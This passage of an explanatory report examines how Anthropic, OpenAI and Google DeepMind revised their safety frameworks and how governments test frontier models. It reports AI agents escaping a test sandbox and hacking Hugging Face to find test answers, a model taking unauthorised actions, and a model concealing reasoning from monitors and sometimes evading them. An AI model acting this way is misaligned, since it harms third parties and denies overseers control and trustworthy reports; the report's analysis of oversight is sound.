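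Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of the policy. The standard lists the attackers from whom the company must protect its model weights. It had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

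Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute so that the company could meet it. He also doubted that the change was small, because the exclusion seemed to cover any employee with access to systems that process model weights, and outsiders could not know how many employees that was.

Anthropic called the edit a minor revision and explained it in the changelog. The biological threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the classifiers on almost any request) is more likely to lead to that than theft is. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore add little to the risk. The other danger ASL-3 then covered, an AI system sabotaging Anthropic's research from within, doesn't depend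 on theft.

These arguments are reasonable, but they were just as good in October 2024, when Anthropic wrote the standard. Anthropic doesn't explain in the changelog why it came to find them persuasive eight days before it had to comply. It did not change the threshold, so the trigger fired on time, but with a somewhat weaker consequence than Anthropic had originally promised.

### The rewrite of February 2026

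By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the next trigger, a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model would reach it once it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have had to publish an affirmative case on misalignment, identifying the main risks from models that pursue their own goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. For models that reach the old threshold, the new version still requires Anthropic to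 report on sabotage risks, but no longer to show that it has reduced them to an acceptable level.

The larger change was to the promise to pause. Anthropic had described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that language and divided the policy into what Anthropic will do alone and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

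| Threshold | Anthropic alone | Recommended for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither misuse nor stolen weights makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| AI that helps expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extends protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advises policymakers on detection | The same argument to a higher standard, probably with security able to stop most state-backed thieves |
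| AI with enough access and skill to sabotage its developer in ways that could lead to catastrophe | Reports on abilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the systems won't do it |
| AI that dramatically speeds up research, above all AI research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, and externally reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users and thieves, the developer's own staff and chief executive, and the models' goals |

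Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. It had hoped that crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its case. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the higher levels' requirements. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which describes its top level of protection for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

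A collective action problem was behind all three. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Williams and Freund also mention the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could bring enormous costs or even a pause.

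The argument from ambiguity is weaker than it looks, because the ASL-3 threshold was also ambiguous and Anthropic treated doubt as enough reason to act. Ambiguity makes it harder to persuade others, but it doesn't stop a company from applying its own safeguards. The real obstacle seems to have been cost. Anthropic could afford the ASL-3 safeguards by itself but didn't think it could afford the next set, and it says it chose to restructure the policy before reaching the levels that would require them.

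Anthropic replaced the old promise with disclosure duties. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" and on which it grades its own progress. It has met several so far, including launching its ambitious security projects by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, nearly three months early, the company completed an automated system for attacking its own bioweapon classifiers. Anthropic had to compare this system with the efforts of all its paid outside testers.

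Risk Reports are due every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must present evidence of what the models can do, describe the safeguards in place, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If their case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve it.

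External review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that an outsider couldn't judge the report's conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text and can publish whatever they like about it, except confidential material.

### When the policy still calls for delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in only two situations, which are described in an appendix on competitors. Both involve highly capable models, which for now means models that meet the AI research threshold. Neither promise would apply to a model that crossed only the biological thresholds.

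In the first, Anthropic has developed such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment until it has one. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor that has such a model or soon will, and all of them can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic must match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay until it can. (A further clause covers a competitor that introduces a better safeguard at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.)

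That leaves out the most likely situation, in which at least one rival is close behind and careless. Anthropic's argument about collective action concerns this case, so the omission is deliberate.

In May 2025, uncertainty about Claude's abilities was enough to bring in the safeguards, but under the appendix, uncertainty about competitors means that neither condition applies and development continues. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments that apply regardless of what rivals do.

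### Four more versions and a threshold met

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by early July 2026. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. Version 3.2 let the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons, and Anthropic introduced version 3.4 on 8 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article of 12 November by Zinner (2026), still links to version 3.4 as the current policy.

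The most important edit, also in version 3.1, was to the threshold for AI research. Anthropic now considers it met in either of two ways:

- its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five;
- AI progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at double the rate it would have without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

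Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the baseline is that compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years compound to an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate would require an 81-fold gain in a single year. Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI's help, so the baseline will always be an estimate.

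Risk Reports have appeared on schedule. The first came out with version 3.0 in February, and the second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), by 15 August, just inside six months. The next is due by about mid-February 2027. The 186-page August report disclosed the classifier gap and other unwelcome news, all of which a company that wanted only good publicity would probably have left out. After recent security incidents, Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low", as SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) noted.

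METR reviewed parts of the August report under looser terms than the policy sets for compulsory reviews. Those terms probably didn't apply yet, because Anthropic hadn't declared the threshold met. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

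By the second review, the margin had become narrow. Anthropic's report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed, which is about how long METR's time horizon takes to double.

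Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its stock market prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic based the decision on its general pace of improvement and on forecasts for future models, not on the behaviour of its existing ones. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold.

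Acting on a forecast is sensible, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already done. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had recognized such an acceleration in the past only afterwards. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic had redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's wider assessment, on the grounds that they could help other developers go faster.

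So far the declaration has had little visible effect. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Much of what the policy requires at this threshold was already under way. The main new duty is compulsory external review, which will be tested when Anthropic next issues a heavily redacted Risk Report covering a highly capable model. The appendix is also relevant now, but Anthropic would have to delay only if it had the necessary evidence about its competitors.

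Anthropic has paused some of its work since dropping the promise, apparently at its own discretion. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents disclosed in late July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

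Amodei also announced an if-then commitment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. At METR's doubling time, models' time horizons grow about 9% in 14 days. The wait is at least easy to define, though Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier.

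### Whether Anthropic broke its word

A promise to pause requires no sacrifice from a company until a pause becomes necessary. Critics argue that if the company withdraws the promise as that point approaches, it was never a commitment, and the company has kept whatever goodwill it earned. That goodwill can be valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice.

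The charge became prominent on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market listing, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, helped launch the "MisAnthropic Statement". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) quotes the statement's central accusation, that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also cited the February decision to drop the pause. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Nobel and Turing prize winners.

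Williams and Freund offer the best defence. They disliked version 3.0 at first but later changed their minds. They argue that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. Using the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred the third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also stress that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

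Amodei's defence is that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei had answered other critics in October by pointing to decisions that cost the company money, such as holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control.

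It remains unclear whether a pause by one company would be futile. A LessWrong post, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, argues that Anthropic's reasoning ignores many of the effects a unilateral pause could have. One such effect, according to Williams and Freund, is that a pause would be a credible sign that Anthropic considers the danger serious, and might prompt others to act when an alarming Risk Report wouldn't. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies for the race itself. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports his view that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

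Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. Amodei's November essay proposes a law with mandatory testing and speed limits. But a month earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that a leaked bill the company had drafted was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

On a narrow reading, Anthropic kept its word. The policy had always allowed amendments, Anthropic changed it openly, and it hadn't declared the relevant threshold crossed. But many people took the commitment to pause as a binding promise, and, as Williams and Freund say, Anthropic failed to correct them. It then withdrew the promise two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out the next threshold. It is fair to describe the trigger as "rewritten before it could fire", and people who relied on the promise have good reason to feel misled.

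The two remaining promises to delay also have little protection against another rewrite. Under version 3.0, the Trust could only advise on changes to the policy, and the powers it gained in April 2026 concern the review of Risk Reports. The board can still amend the policy, including those promises, without the Trust's agreement.

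## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also judge their models against thresholds that they set and can change themselves. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to publish similar frameworks. Four more companies signed afterwards.

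The signatories agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Each company had to name thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published policies. Signatories such as IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung are not among them. Only eight of the policies contain conditions for halting development. Those from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI have none, although stopping was their most demanding promise.

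### How a test result becomes a duty

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds in each of three areas of capability. A model is *High* if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and *Critical* if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

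| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work on a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
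| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI must have adequate security controls while it develops a model rated High. If the model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misuse before release. For a High rating in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model's own misaligned behaviour before using the model internally on a large scale.

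At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had specified none, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The length of a halt would therefore depend partly on how fast OpenAI could specify them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the new version, objected that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities and that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

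OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but a model that passes one doesn't automatically activate the trigger. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, which weighs them with other evidence and can order a deeper study. If the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject that recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI doesn't need any outsider's agreement to make the decision or to change the framework.

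One of the two ways to meet the self-improvement threshold would also take months. A model can meet it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". If "several" means three, OpenAI would see about 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the second condition was met.

Google DeepMind tries to avoid this problem with an early warning. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on *Critical Capability Levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Google sets an *alert threshold* below each level, low enough to warn of a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches this threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.

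The plan will usually involve safeguards. But if Google decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may raise the alert threshold instead. That makes sense if a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means that a higher threshold may be the only result of an alert.

Google needs a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it can release a model that reaches a critical level. It also needs one before high-risk internal use of models that speed up or automate AI research. The framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify further.

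Google does not commit to halting development at any of these levels. It recommends a security standard for each level but can accept a lower one, for example if rivals apply that lower standard to similar models. For a model that could automate the work of any Google team improving AI, it recommends very strong protection of the model weights and says the whole industry must adopt this protection. In February 2026, Anthropic similarly separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry.

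Google must review the framework at least once a year, and its corporate governance bodies review any new version. It has revised the text about every eight months. The latest revision, in April 2026, added *Tracked Capability Levels* for risks that are significant but less than severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls this an improvement but describes the new governance section as thin, and notes that this was the only version Google published without a press release.

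### Thresholds reached or not ruled out

Most of these triggers have been set off by uncertainty about what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI and Google had similar cases.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Evidence | What followed |
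|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks | Strong results on hacking tests | Google sped up work on safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry | Nothing definitive; OpenAI acted as a precaution | OpenAI released it with High-level safeguards |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Relevant technical knowledge | Google released it with added safeguards |
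| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity | Nothing definitive; OpenAI again acted as a precaution | OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, not ruled out | Internal tests and expert assessments | OpenAI paused some work and tightened security |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | The same level, now declared reached | The model found and exploited unknown flaws in well-defended software | OpenAI released it two days later |

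OpenAI had prepared for some of these moments. It described its planned biological safeguards in June 2025, a month before it needed them. In December, a Bloomberg bulletin reported that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025). Two months later, OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity.

Companies have sometimes published their safety assessments after release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model card, the document that reports on testing. OpenAI released its research tool, deep research, in early February 2025 and published the safety assessment near the end of the month. The delays don't show that either company skipped its tests, but people were using the models for weeks before outsiders could check whether they had come close to a threshold.

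### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious test of OpenAI's framework came from a model it never meant to release. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models when groups of AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

OpenAI received the decisive security alert on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It could have reacted earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the team's observations were, and the hacking tests resumed.

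OpenAI had already rated one of the models involved, the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. Most of the activity came from an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI (2026) called "even more capable" when it first disclosed the incident. OpenAI can't have designated that model Critical, because it later said the first model to receive that designation was Astra, which played no part in the attack.

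The internal model arguably deserved a Critical rating. Its agents had been given only a test to solve, but they planned and carried out an attack on a real company's production systems without human direction. That looks very much like the second half of the Critical definition. OpenAI could reply that the attack doesn't show what a single model could do, because the agents pooled their work and used an enormous amount of computing. It could also argue that Hugging Face may not count as a well-defended target. Both points are fair, but an attacker could also run many agents at once.

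The framework's requirements were weakest during testing. To learn the most that a model can do, OpenAI has to test a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. OpenAI deliberately left its production safeguards off, and later concluded from retrospective tests that they would have prevented the incident. The High level did require security controls during development, but the rules on misalignment applied to large-scale internal deployment, and it is debatable whether a test counts as deployment. Testing whether the model met a trigger's condition therefore created a danger that the trigger didn't clearly cover.

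Once the break-in came to light, the framework required little. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected, it must verify this and review whether they are sufficient. It went much further. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it did the following:

- It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work case by case.
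- It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.
- It required stronger isolation for work that runs code written by models.
- It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tool-using tests for models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring costs roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers.

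The new monitoring system has its own trigger. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff from three teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The High and Critical thresholds, by contrast, have no deadline, and work continues until somebody makes a decision.

OpenAI introduced these rules before adding them to the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI planned to revise the framework. OpenAI said only that it would "evolve" the text to connect safeguards across training and deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers each stage of a model's life, starting with containment during research, the stage at which the July agents escaped.

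### Astra and the order to halt

Seventeen days after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules, let the rest continue, and monitored every agentic use of the model.

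Over the next few weeks, the evidence became stronger. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than Sol. In expert-led trials, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the threshold.

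In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared Astra Critical and also judged its safeguards good enough for release. The order to halt therefore never clearly applied, because OpenAI hadn't declared Astra Critical before 1 September and considered the safeguards sufficient from that date.

There is a good case that this trigger fired in time, because OpenAI acted while it was still unsure, 25 days before it had an answer, and accepted delays to a major product. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers. In tests modelled on the July incident, Sol without its production safeguards pursued decoy targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

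But the framework contained no Critical standard to compare these safeguards with, so OpenAI must have decided what would be sufficient in the same few weeks in which it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Much of the monitoring depends on reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that this happened under instruction and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. Still, one of the main safeguards was weaker for the first model that the framework treated as Critical.

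### When a rival takes less care

The marginal risk provision in OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with information to back this up.

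The argument for the provision, like Anthropic's case against pausing alone, is that one company's restraint may protect nobody. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will mostly inconvenience legitimate users.

But every company can reason this way. If two companies each release an unprotected model, either can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little because attackers would use the other, even though the two companies together created the whole danger. OpenAI's third condition requires its safeguards to be stronger than the worst company's, but they could be only slightly stronger. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated 8, 6 and 3 out of 10, and the company rated 3 releases a dangerous model. If the other two had provisions like OpenAI's, both could lower their safeguards to 4.

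Google's rules are looser on this point. When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If similar models have few safeguards, it treats the risk added by its own release as likely to be low. It doesn't have to announce when it relies on this argument, or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

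OpenAI doesn't appear to have used its provision. It would have to announce publicly that it had, and it defended Astra's release on the strength of the safeguards. However, when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments," including what rivals have released and how they protect it. A rival with weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI invoking the provision or announcing that it had.

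In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger, and leaves the details to a separate agreement in each case.

This addresses a real danger, because two developers close to the finish may each cut safety work for fear of losing. If one withdraws, the other has more time. The leader would also gain the help of OpenAI's staff and computing power. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough, careful enough and committed to the right values, and it would give up an enormous business by saying yes. If several rivals are close, its withdrawal would leave the others racing. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared limits instead calls for all of them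 to slow down.

OpenAI has never publicly named a project that meets the charter's condition. That was unsurprising in 2018, when nobody was near AGI. It is harder to explain now that Altman has called AGI a "near term thing", since OpenAI's closest competitors are presumably not far behind. Either OpenAI thinks none of them is careful enough, which it hasn't said, or it no longer treats the promise as in force.

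### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

The benchmark behind these low marks comes from industries with decades of experience, so a comparison within the AI industry is more informative. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%.

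Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they hadn't already listed. The break-in at Hugging Face seven months later showed why this matters, because OpenAI tracked hacking ability as a risk but had not prepared for agents pooling their efforts during a test. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Plans for handling a loss of control over AI systems mostly described research still to be done. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero.

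The wording also left companies considerable discretion. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and several measured their own risk against that of competitors. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

The study assessed what companies had written, not how well they carried it out, so a high score does not guarantee good conduct. Anthropic ranked first with a policy that still included the promise to pause, and it dropped that promise two months later.

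Precise promises may also become riskier. As Stelling and colleagues note, a California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "we will halt" gives a regulator far more to enforce than one that writes "we may consider halting". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices the law does not require.

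## Government testing agreements with AI labs in the United States and Britain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models under their safety frameworks, and each company decides what its results mean. The American and British governments also test many of these models, often before release, with the developer's consent. Their agreements give officials access to a model, but no published term gives them a say in whether the company releases it.

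### The 2024 memoranda

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Biden administration had set up the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, after a 2023 executive order. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each memorandum as a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart.

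Sixteen companies, including these two, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, pointed out that the new agreements went further because they let officials review the models.

Under these memoranda, the planned release of a major new model triggers the institute's access to it. NIST didn't say who decides whether a model is major, or how long before release the institute must receive it. The timing matters a lot because testers with two months can design new tests around a model's weaknesses, while testers with three days will mostly run the tests they already have.

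NIST also gave no duration, amendment procedure or exit terms. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding. If so, either side could leave at any time and would have little need for an exit clause. A company that refused to provide its next model would risk some embarrassment, but the agency could not sue to enforce the memorandum.

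### A new government and new terms

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked the 2023 order. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the centre had been expected to shift from AI safety to speeding AI up. But it kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Lutnick also made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

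On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also disclosed that the centre had renegotiated its older partnerships to "reflect CAISI's directives from the secretary of commerce and America's AI Action Plan". A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST gave no date for the renegotiation, but the White House published the Action Plan in July 2025, so the parties presumably changed the terms between then and May 2026.

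The table compares what NIST has disclosed about the two rounds.

| Subject | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | The same two on updated terms, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Testers | The institute | The centre and evaluators from across government, in classified settings where necessary |
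| British role | Works with the institute on feedback to the companies | None mentioned |
| Response to findings | The institute suggests improvements | Companies make "voluntary product improvements" |
| Duration, amendment and exit | Not stated | Not stated |

According to NIST, a change of government led to the new terms. MeriTalk, another site on government technology, also reported that the centre had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST didn't mention a scheduled review or a capability threshold, or say that either company had asked to reopen the terms.

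The three new agreements probably owed more to advances in AI capability than to the plan published the previous summer. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Anthropic confirmed that it was discussing the model with officials. The day before NIST's announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering executive action on cybersecurity and clearance of new models before release. Axios called this a sharp change for a White House that had wanted rapid innovation without guardrails. None of this shows that Mythos caused the agreements, but the plan does not easily explain their timing.

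NIST added that it had drafted the agreements "with the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". This is the closest thing to a review clause in anything NIST has published about the agreements. The flexibility could come from an amendment procedure or just from loose wording.

The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models still unreleased. That is roughly two a month since the first memoranda, a respectable pace for an organisation with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

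### The order to withdraw Fable 5

Five weeks later, the government forced a model off the market without using the agreements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. According to Quartz (2026), the US government, the British institute and other outside testers had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break the models' safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

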